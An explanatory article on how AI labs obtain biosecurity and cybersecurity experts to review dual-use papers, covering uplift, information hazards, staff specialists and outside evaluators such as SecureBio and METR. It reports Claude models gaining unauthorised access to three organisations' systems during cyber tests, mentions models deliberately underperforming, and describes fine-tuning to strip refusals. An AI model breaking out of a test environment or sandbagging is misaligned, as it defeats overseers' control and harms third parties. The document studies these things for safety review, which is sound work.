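# How AI Labs Obtain Biosecurity and Cybersecurity Expertise to Review Their Papers

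## What the experts are asked to decide

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish some research that touches on biology or computer security, such as models that design proteins or systems that find flaws in software. The same work can help people who develop medicines or repair programs and people who want to do damage. Before such a paper is published, someone has to judge whether its text, code, data or model would give an attacker real help. Most AI researchers cannot judge that, so labs turn to domain experts, who are trained in biosecurity or cybersecurity rather than machine learning. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* distinguishes biosecurity, which concerns the deliberate misuse of biology, from biosafety, which concerns accidents.

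There is much less public evidence about how labs review papers than about how they release models. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates its access to 26 October, its preliminary findings to 30 October and its final report to 13 November. It also describes a weakness in the model's refusals that OpenAI corrected after SecureBio reported it. Model reports also have a reporting standard, a checklist named STREAM, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent releases against it. Comparable records for papers are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish material there only after careful review by domain experts,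 but this is a policy, not an account of a review. Proposed frameworks and old disputes over biology papers therefore tell us more about what reviewers ought to ask than we know about what labs' reviewers actually ask.

### Dual use, information hazards and uplift

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the same information underlies bioweapons, antidotes and vaccines. By that measure much of biology is dual use, and a reviewer who objected to all of it would halt research in the field. US policy has therefore focused on a narrower class called dual-use research of concern, which is work that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security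 on a significant scale. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for a biosecurity centre at the US think tank RAND, applies this definition to information.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a working method for causing harm. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies it to biology. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme illustrates two ways such a hazard can work. According to Atanda and colleagues, the group's deputy leader drew on methods from peer-reviewed articles. Lewis and colleagues add that American worry about bioterrorism had prompted the group to start the programme. Biosecurity specialists sometimes call this second effect an attention hazard, in which a publication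 gives someone the idea for a harmful act even if it doesn't explain how to carry it out.

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from a paper or a model, compared with what they could already find. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, name internet search engines as one baseline for this comparison. For models, researchers can measure uplift directly. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five in a group that had only the internet. That result is already dated, because *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes part of the lack of uplift to wrong advice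 from mid-2025 models and finds that 2026 models give better advice. A lab is unlikely to run a trial of that size for each paper, so the reviewer has to estimate uplift by judgment.

### What a lab releases with a paper

A paper rarely travels alone. Its authors may also post software, datasets and a trained model, and each part can carry a different risk.

| Part | What it contains | How it could help an attacker |
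|---|---|---|
| Findings | The claim that something works | Tells a capable group which route is worth trying |
| Methods | The steps that produced the result | Spares the reader trial and error |
| Prompts | The wording given to a model, including test questions and attacks | May work at once on a model that anyone can use |
| Code | Software that carries out the method | Lets less skilled people repeat the work |
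| Data | Sequences, measurements, test sets | Supplies material for training another model |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Saves the cost of training |

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why different parts of a publication matter to different people. A strong scientific insight helps skilled groups that fell just short of discovering it themselves. Code helps less skilled people more, since a skilled group could rebuild it from the text. Weights matter most to those who cannot afford to train the model.

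The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that developers publish their main results in general terms, unless a result confirms a specific new biological threat. For prompts, it recommends publishing an example test question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of the virus. It recommends keeping a working attack on a particular model private until the developer has fixed the weakness, or for a set period such as 12 months. These tiers cover only reports of safety tests, but other kinds of papers can be sorted the same way.

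So a lab has more choices than publishing or staying silent. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, makes this point in its recommendations to AI labs, and adds that a lab can release withheld work later but cannot take back what it has released. Removing a paper can even draw attention to it, as Steinn Sigurðsson, who helps run a large preprint server, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

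### The questions

The RAND framework of Atanda and colleagues contains 26 questions, spread over two forms. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a shorter set of factors. Most of what they ask comes down to this:

- What could a reader do afterwards that they could not do before?
- Who could do it?
- How bad would it be?
- What would defenders gain?
- Which cuts would lower the risk while keeping the science?

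To judge what a reader would gain from a paper, the expert has to know what is already available and which step is holding attackers up. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous one to publish. That piece may be a practical laboratory skill rather than an experimental result. Public facts can still be dangerous when brought together. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that receiving all the information in one synthesised answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Authors may also argue that a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument because every lab could make it, and would have researchers ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt.

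A published result usually helps some potential misusers but not others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes work that lowers barriers for novices from work that raises the ceiling of harm for experts, and a paper could do one without the other. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, are widening the Goldilocks zone. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents and found that they could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, so a reviewer can no longer assume that a tool is safe because it is hard to use.

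On severity, Pannu and colleagues would put diseases that spread from person to person first, because toxins and non-transmissible pathogens are self-limiting. They write about testing models, but the ranking applies to papers too. They also advise against relying on lists of named pathogens, because a paper that mentions no listed organism may still show how to give one a dangerous property. The RAND framework scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 each and places the pair on a grid. It includes a warning about unlikely catastrophes, since chances of 0.01% and 1% can fall into the same box even though, for equal damage, the expected harm differs a hundredfold.

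It is easy to undervalue how much publishing helps defenders. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin got permission to publish without its genetic sequence, because no antitoxin existed. Lewis and colleagues report that withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally received the strain, their results contradicted the original claims that the toxin was new and resisted existing antitoxins. Caution had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed. The stakes were higher in the 2001 mousepox case, in which Australian researchers made a virus related to smallpox that killed vaccinated mice. Critics thought the paper gave attackers a hint, while some experts thought it helped by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs.

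Cuts also have drawbacks. Lynda Stuart, a panellist at the National Academies workshop, observed that releasing a model without some of its data makes it less useful for countermeasures, and that a determined attacker could retrain it on other data. The Frontier Model Forum now warns that AI agents may be able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open software. A cut that would have stopped most readers a few years ago may now only slow them down, and the expert has to estimate by how much.

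### Why the authors cannot answer alone

Machine-learning researchers know how their model performs on a test, but they usually don't know which laboratory step defeats most attempts, what a hostile group already has, or how quickly a health agency would notice an attack. Drawing on about 15 years in and around biodefence, Turner (2026) focuses in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* on the gap between what biological tests of AI measure and an estimate of real-world risk. A high score is evidence about the model, but drawing conclusions about attackers from it requires knowledge that the score doesn't provide.

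Even biosecurity researchers do not always have the expertise to answer a review's questions. The RAND form includes questions about export controls, early detection of misuse and the chances of tracing a culprit, which Atanda and colleagues concede may be beyond the study team. They accept "I don't know" as an answer and leave closer examination to the organisation's leadership, with outside experts where needed.

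Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, told the National Academies workshop about publishing without such help. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues used their AI model to design molecules with properties similar to those of known toxins, including a chemical weapon, and they then described the exercise in an article. He had no training in dual-use questions, did no risk assessment and, as the owner, oversaw his own work. People with malicious aims later contacted him about the technology, and he refused them. He said he would probably not have published if he had foreseen the consequences. Journals are only a partial safeguard. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the same workshop that editors consult several experts in borderline cases but lack "a really good general solution".

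The experts also depend on the authors for information. A virologist may not know how cheaply someone could retrain a released model, or whether deleting a file from a code repository would make any difference.

### Biology and software

If a paper describes a flaw in a program, a reviewer can test the attack against a copy on an isolated machine. The program's owner can then fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in 2020 that owners could often produce a patch within weeks and distribute it by automatic update. This is why security researchers tend to favour coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner first and publish once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

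A reviewer who suspects a biological danger often has no safe way to test for it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that acquiring a dangerous agent, or even a controlled part of one, could be a crime whatever the motive. Demonstrating the threat may also increase the danger, because proof that something works is useful to an attacker. There may also be no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote, as an example of a virus that is very hard to defend against.

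The biologist therefore has to decide from partial evidence. Stuart told the National Academies workshop that an AI-generated design is only a hypothesis on a computer until someone makes it. That is still true, but more of these designs now work when they are made. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, turned 16 AI-generated genomes into working viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

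Whether a weakness can be patched doesn't always depend on whether it is biological or digital. Microsoft researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could evade the software that screens DNA orders, but suppliers could patch that software. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, an attack that Shevlane and Dafoe cite because it exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can remove.

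### An invented example

Suppose a lab trains a model to redesign laundry-detergent enzymes so they keep working in hot water. The team makes 200 designs, finds that 60 survive a hot wash, and plans to release the paper, the code, the measurements and the weights.

This paper is written as detergent research, but a domain expert sees a general method for making proteins more stable and asks whether it would work on a toxin. The Frontier Model Forum lists stability and persistence in the environment among the properties that, if optimised, could increase the maximum possible harm. Without making a toxin, the expert could look at which protein families the training data cover and ask how the model compares with existing free tools.

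Most readers with only the paper would gain little, because they would have to build the model themselves. Someone with the model's weights could skip that work but would still need a laboratory. A more stable toxin could hurt many people but would not spread between them, so the worst case would be much less severe than a pandemic. The method might also help defenders, such as vaccine makers whose proteins spoil without refrigeration.

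If the expert scores likelihood at 3 and consequence at 2, the paper is an intermediate risk on the grid of Atanda and colleagues, and the standard advice is to publish without hazardous details such as the methodology or sensitive data. For a machine-learning paper, this would remove most of what other researchers want. A narrower option is to remove toxin families from the training data, retrain the model, and release the new weights with the full method and all the enzyme measurements. Other labs could still test the detergent claim. The authors would need to tell the expert how easily someone could train the missing ability back in. If it would take only an afternoon, the lab might give the weights only to vetted applicants. If a free tool already stabilises toxins just as well, withholding the weights would reduce the risk very little, and the expert should say so.

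## Specialists on the lab's own staff

The expert who reads the detergent paper could be a colleague of its authors. AI companies now employ virologists, chemists and security researchers. Their job advertisements describe the work in some detail, and nearly all of it involves testing models. There seems to be no full public account of how in-house biosecurity or cybersecurity specialists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta review a colleague's paper.

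### How a draft reaches a specialist

Google has the best-documented review process, mostly because of news reporting. In 2020 Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" round to its standard review, which checks papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. The next year Google was testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and guide authors through review. An executive told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. By April 2025 DeepMind researchers needed several approvals to publish, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which cites the Financial Times.

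Google built these checks around reputation, law and competition rather than biosecurity, but a dangerous draft would probably take a similar route. The authors would answer screening questions, and a manager would pass anything worrying to someone who understands it. The screening is the weak point, because the detergent team could truthfully answer that its paper involves no pathogens or toxins, and then no biologist would see it. Asking whether the method would work on other proteins would catch the paper, but someone with biological training has to think of that question.

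Anthropic staff have said publicly that the company weighs each release case by case and has a formal information-hazard review for difficult ones. They declined to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish because they said it would be irresponsible. Conjecture, a smaller AI company, has been more open. Under its *Information Hazard Policy*, every secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it. One coordinator, the chief executive, has access to all such projects, and other executives are next in line for the role. He would still need a biologist to tell him whether a virology result was dangerous.

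The specialist needs to read the draft together with its code, data and weights, and can then clear the paper, ask for cuts or refer it to someone outside the lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, illustrates what cuts can look like. It found that AI models could help people with little training in biology match or beat experts on some tasks. The researchers conceded in their impact statement that this finding is itself an attention hazard. They published aggregated results and left out operational and instructional detail. They justified publishing on the grounds that it gave early warning to people who design safeguards.

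A specialist on staff can also get involved in a study before there is a draft, while an outsider who receives the finished manuscript can only suggest cuts. In one biology study, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a method of cloning DNA, a basic laboratory technique, and reported a 79-fold gain in efficiency. Because of the biosecurity implications, the company used a harmless experimental system and limited the scope of the task.

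Staff can work quickly because they need no new contract and can question the authors the same day. They can also test models that nobody outside the lab has seen. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with two downloadable models, describes a test that an outsider would have struggled to run. OpenAI used its own training software to train internal versions of the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, to see how far an attacker could get. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the work and concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching its model. The same two checks would suit any paper released with model weights.

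### The people the labs employ

The job closest to judging research is at Google DeepMind, which sought a *Research Scientist, Biosecurity, Science* in a now-closed advertisement. The job was in the unit behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The scientist would assess the risks of biological AI models in depth, anticipate how someone might misuse them and design countermeasures. The job required a biology doctorate and experience in analysing protein structures and sequences, which is the right background for reviewing the detergent paper. The listed duties did not include clearing colleagues' manuscripts, although the scientist would be an obvious person to ask.

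Google DeepMind's other specialists mostly test general-purpose models. The job advertised in *Senior Virologist, DeepMind* is to develop biology evaluations that help managers decide on model releases. The job in *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind*, posted in July 2026, also includes summarising technical risks for executives. The *Chemist* advertisement covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* includes cybersecurity tests.

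OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* assesses the quality of red-teaming reports and runs the final biological-risk review of submissions to the company's bio bounty, which rewards outside researchers for their findings. The specialist weighs each submission's severity, impact and novelty. These skills would transfer easily to reviewing a manuscript, but the documents the specialist reviews are about OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* has a broader job, which covers how attackers might use AI in biology, cybersecurity and attack planning, and works with separate leads for biology and cyber.

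Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) is for biologists who help build safety and oversight mechanisms, and the first duty listed is evaluating the capabilities of new models. According to another copy of the listing, the scientist also contributes to model cards, blog posts and policy documents. Helping to write a safety document is different from deciding whether a colleague's paper is safe. *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, apparently also an Anthropic post, includes acting as an "escalation point for biological content". This could cover papers, though the neighbouring duties concern filters and red-teaming. On the security side, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* describes a team within Anthropic's policy organisation.

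Meta's equivalent is a Preparedness team. According to the job posting *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, its engineers build tests for cybersecurity, chemical security and biosecurity, and company leaders act on the results during model launches and policy reviews. The posting lists experience in biology, chemistry or security among the qualifications, alongside machine-learning skills. Microsoft's researchers did the DNA screening work described earlier, so the company has people who understand biological misuse, but this doesn't show who clears its papers.

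The advertisements differ widely in how much domain knowledge they require. The pay figures for the Meta job and OpenAI's cybersecurity post come from the advertisements *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2026) and *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*.

| Employer and post | Background sought | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, principal virologist | 15 years with high-consequence pathogens in a security, defence or biosecurity setting | $307,000–427,000 |
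| Google DeepMind, chemist on a 12-month contract | Doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry and at least two further years | $166,000–244,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming specialist | 8 years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | $158,400–320,000 |
| OpenAI, cyber-risk researcher | Deep learning and software engineering; cybersecurity is "nice to have" | $380,000–500,000 |
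| OpenAI, threat modeler | Threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking | $325,000 |
| Anthropic, biological safety scientist | Doctorate in a life science, or equivalent experience | $300,000 |
| Meta, preparedness engineer | At least two years' experience | $217,000 |

A job title is therefore a poor guide to expertise. OpenAI's cyber-risk researcher builds safeguards and may have no security background, yet the job's pay range starts well above the top of the biosafety specialist's. Biosecurity knowledge was likewise only "good to have" for OpenAI's *Lead Research Engineer / Scientist, Chemical & Biological Risk*. This makes sense for people who build filters, since the work is mostly machine learning, but they may not be able to tell whether a paper on toxins gives too much away.

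Technical posts seldom seem to require a security clearance. Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator*, who looks into chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, can be hired without one, though an active Top Secret clearance is an advantage. Anthropic wants a current or recent clearance for a cyber policy post. DeepMind's chemist has to pass a background check, and candidates from national security jobs can offer classified reports instead of published papers.

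### Gaps in coverage

Anthropic calls its Frontier Red Team "small" and "focused", and no small team can cover all of biology, chemistry and computer security. A virologist knows how viruses spread and how laboratories grow them, but reviewing the detergent paper requires knowledge of protein stability and toxins, and a paper on chemical synthesis requires a different specialist. Likewise, a security expert who studies attacks on machine-learning models may know little about industrial control systems.

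Labs are hiring to fill some of the gaps. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, in fields that included explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. Some of these jobs are for enforcement analysts, who deal with misuse of the company's AI systems, so they may add little to its capacity to review papers. Labs also draw on outside expertise. *Research Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke), ML*, an advertisement for a job on an Anthropic safeguards team, mentions uplift testing with government laboratories, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company consulted outside experts at every stage of its biology safety work.

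Staff specialists may often help most by recognising that a paper falls outside their field and knowing whom to call. OpenAI's biosafety specialist is already responsible for finding outside experts for red-teaming. A lab could have its specialists do the same for paper review with little extra effort.

### Judging an employer's work

Staff reviewers get their salaries from the company whose papers they review, and they often own shares in it. The OpenAI jobs in the table come with equity, and DeepMind's principal virologist role comes with a target bonus of 30% and shares. These incentives might lead reviewers to approve a paper too easily if it makes the company look good.

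A company that gains from publishing an impressive protein model may still lose from publishing a flaw in its own product. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains why he left Google DeepMind after seven years as a security researcher. He believes that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and he writes that DeepMind's leadership did not share this view and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He says he had managed to write his papers only through a "willingness to just force my way through". This is one side of a dispute, and Carlini kept the details of his complaints private and was about to join Anthropic, a competitor. His account does show that a lab can employ a leading security expert and still have other people control what he publishes.

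Reviewers may also change how a paper reads without removing anything dangerous. Dave and Dastin report that a senior Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on content recommendation. A safety reviewer who works for the same company as the researchers could face similar requests, and outsiders might find them hard to detect. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) carries a notice that the internal version has more detail on company secrets, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers. All three are reasonable to withhold, but when a company cuts material for both commercial and safety reasons, readers have to trust that it hasn't passed off one kind of cut as the other.

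A different problem arises when the person who designs a test also interprets its results. DeepMind's chemist builds the evaluations, runs them and then briefs executives who make the "Go/No-Go" decision on releasing a model. If the chemist overlooked a route to a weapon when writing the test, he or she will probably miss it in the briefing too. In biology such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. "You can't test biology end to end", Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished. For its open models, OpenAI had an advisory group review the testers' work before reaching a conclusion, and it also took outside feedback. For papers, the simplest precaution is to have each draft cleared by a specialist who did not help to write it, though that may be difficult at a lab with only one virologist.

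### Whether only insiders can judge

Labs can argue that outsiders see too little to judge well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lends this some support, arguing that employee-like access is necessary to assess the risks of AI that developers use inside their own companies. Outside evaluators may get far less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of disclosure that range from mere assertions about a lab's internal tests to full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

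Both works treat access as something a lab can choose to give outsiders, which weakens the argument for relying on employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes putting independent assessors inside the company. It describes pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI as valuable but limited in scope. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to embedded evaluators. The pilots examined internal use of AI rather than papers, so they don't show how well an embedded biologist would review papers for publication.

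Insiders usually have less of an advantage when reviewing papers, because most of what a reviewer needs will soon be public and the lab can send an outside expert the draft, code and data in confidence. Staff know more when the danger depends on information the lab keeps private, such as an unreleased model or test results left out of the paper. The detergent paper involves little of that, so a toxin specialist with the draft and the weights could probably judge it better than a virologist on staff.

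## Contracted evaluators and red-team firms

A lab with a virologist but no toxin specialist can hire one from outside. OpenAI regularly pays outside organisations to examine its models, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides their work into three forms. OpenAI designed all three to assess models, not to clear papers for publication. But in one case the outside evaluators read a draft research paper, and the record of what they asked for is unusually complete.

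### The three forms of outside assessment

| Form | What the outsider receives | What the outsider does | What the outsider returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | An early version of the model, sometimes without safeguards, and some of the lab's own results | Runs tests of its own design | A finding about what the model can do |
| Methodology review | The lab's methods, descriptions of its data, and transcripts of its tests | Looks for ways the lab could have missed a danger | Written recommendations |
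| Expert probing | A model that answers any request | Tries realistic tasks from his or her own field | Scores and comments in a survey |

Independent evaluation gives outside testers the most freedom. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, among other things. Those testing biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered. Several organisations could also read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may show when it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI cites SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as one example of independent evaluation.

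In a methodology review, outside experts check how a lab tested for danger but don't run the tests themselves. OpenAI recommends this where a test needs computing power and engineering skill that few organisations outside the big labs have. The reviewers have to trust that the lab has described the experiment accurately.

For expert probing, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to devise their own biological scenarios and work through them with versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that never refuse. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards. The scores add practical judgment that a fixed list of questions lacks, but they are still opinions, and someone who has grown viruses for ten years may not remember which steps a beginner would fail at.

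For the detergent paper, an independent evaluator could test whether the model also stabilises harmless proteins that resemble toxins. An expert could attempt a realistic design task and report where they got stuck, and a methodology reviewer could judge whether the paper's safety checks were thorough enough to catch a problem. The lab would still need someone to read the manuscript and decide whether its methods section reveals too much.

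### The gpt-oss review

Before releasing its two downloadable gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI ran the internal misuse tests discussed earlier on the larger one, because it could not take the weights back after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

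The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused them. They then trained one version on biology material and web browsing, and another on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The cyber version hardly improved. The biology version improved on several tests but on average still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be under its "High" danger threshold.

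Such low scores are reassuring only if the researchers tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, since a half-hearted attempt would also produce them. OpenAI therefore asked three outsiders to check the method: SecureBio; METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; and Daniel Kang, a researcher cited in the paper for his work on AI agents that exploit software flaws.

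#### What the reviewers saw and what they could say

According to METR, which worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI initially shared an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. The results in the draft came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried the method first. The reviewers then questioned the authors in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence them.

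Under its guidelines, OpenAI accepted a recommendation only if it improved the attempts to draw out dangerous capabilities or added tests, and only if it was relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered mitigations, meaning ways to reduce the danger. Fourteen business days is enough time for another training run or a corrected test, but probably not for a new laboratory trial.

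METR gave no view on whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes its own weights for others to build on.

#### What METR recommended

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Seven of the 17 were about drawing out the model's full ability, and another six were about further tests. The remaining four were one low-priority mitigation and three requests for information.

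Several of them dealt with a single test, ProtocolQA, in which the model reads a laboratory procedure containing a mistake, along with the failed result, and must say how to fix the procedure. METR concentrated on it because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. If the test was unreliable, or if the model had had too little practice at that kind of question, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

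METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also had o3 insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them, but gpt-oss still scored below the experts. Finally, OpenAI added a test built from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These procedures were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

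Another urgent request was to report refusals separately from failures. On the paper's long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the maliciously trained version scored above the human expert baseline. A reader who saw only the zero might think the model lacked the knowledge.

METR also wanted graphs showing whether using more computing power when answering would raise the scores, and a clearer account of what an attacker with fewer resources could afford. OpenAI provided both, although METR notes that the graphs in the paper cover only one test. In the sixth urgent item, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" and a justification for them.

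#### What OpenAI adopted

METR writes that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The sixth urgent item, a request that OpenAI clarify its criteria, may account for the difference, because OpenAI lists it among the changes it made while METR considers it only partially addressed.

According to the model card, the reviewers together submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, SecureBio and Kang made only five between them, but they would have had to mark six as high-urgency to bring the total to 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or divided some differently. The counts are a rough guide to the reviewers' influence anyway, because rewording a paragraph counts the same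 as running a new experiment.

OpenAI explained why it turned down three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted the model to make several attempts and keep the best one in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little from extending it to the rest.
- Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test measures something its other tests miss.
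- The third was to estimate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refuse the harmless substitute questions used in testing, so the comparison would reveal little.

These replies are probably more useful to an outside reader than the totals, because another expert can disagree with a stated reason.

METR's complaint about the thresholds remained unresolved. OpenAI first told METR that it classifies models through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure. METR could therefore check whether OpenAI had measured the model well, but not whether the results were within the thresholds.

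The online commentary *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* identifies much the same gap. It praises the choice of experts but says their view of the overall interpretation is unclear. It also gives a perhaps 25% chance that the model will in retrospect seem to have met the "High" threshold. That is one person's guess, but the outside experts published nothing that contradicts it, because OpenAI had not asked them for a verdict.

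#### Whether the paper itself was safe to publish

The reviewers read a draft paper, but there is no sign that OpenAI asked them whether publishing it would help an attacker. A recommendation to cut a passage would not have fitted the guidelines as METR describes them. Wallace and colleagues address the question in one short paragraph. They accept that their paper could inform someone who wants to train a model for harm, but argue that the value of transparency outweighs this risk because they share only high-level details. They also withheld the weights of the dangerous versions.

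Their decision seems reasonable, since researchers had already shown several ways to remove a model's refusals. But the outside reviewers were well placed to check it, because they had seen non-public details of the training data and could have compared them with what the authors planned to publish. Asking them would have added one question to a review already under way.

### What each firm can judge

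SecureBio is the obvious choice for a biology paper. It has its own knowledge tests on human pathogens, molecular biology and virology troubleshooting. For gpt-oss, it also gave the model design tasks and had people probe it by hand. It found that the maliciously trained version generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the strongest open model. Two newer open models came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI had to make those comparisons itself. A contractor's comparison of a model with its rivals can go out of date within weeks, and so can a reviewer's opinion that a paper adds nothing to what is freely available.

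METR's strength is experimental design. Its advice on ProtocolQA required an understanding of how the test worked and how much depended on it, but most of the advice required no knowledge of viruses. On a biology paper, METR could judge whether the experiments support a claim that a model is harmless, but a lab would want a biologist to decide whether the methods are too detailed to publish.

Some contractors help write the tests. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific on questions and scoring guides about biological threats because the firm had experience with dangerous agents in a national security setting. Such experience is useful for reviewing a manuscript because it includes knowing which details people in the field learn only from each other.

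For computer security, several labs use Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that it was founded in 2023, has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million. In a typical test, Irregular instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack in an isolated environment and scores how well it does. Sometimes the task is impossible, and Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. It then recommends safeguards. A firm like this could test whether an attack described in a paper works against a realistic network, which someone could only estimate from reading the paper.

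Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites a CNBC report that only a small number of organisations can do the most advanced work of this kind, and names METR and Apollo Research alongside Irregular. Apollo is better known for studying whether models deceive the people who use them. There seems to be no public example of any of these organisations clearing a lab's paper for publication, though they have the skills to judge parts of one.

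### The 2026 incidents at Irregular

Hiring a specialist can create its own risks. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests run with Irregular. The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reported that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

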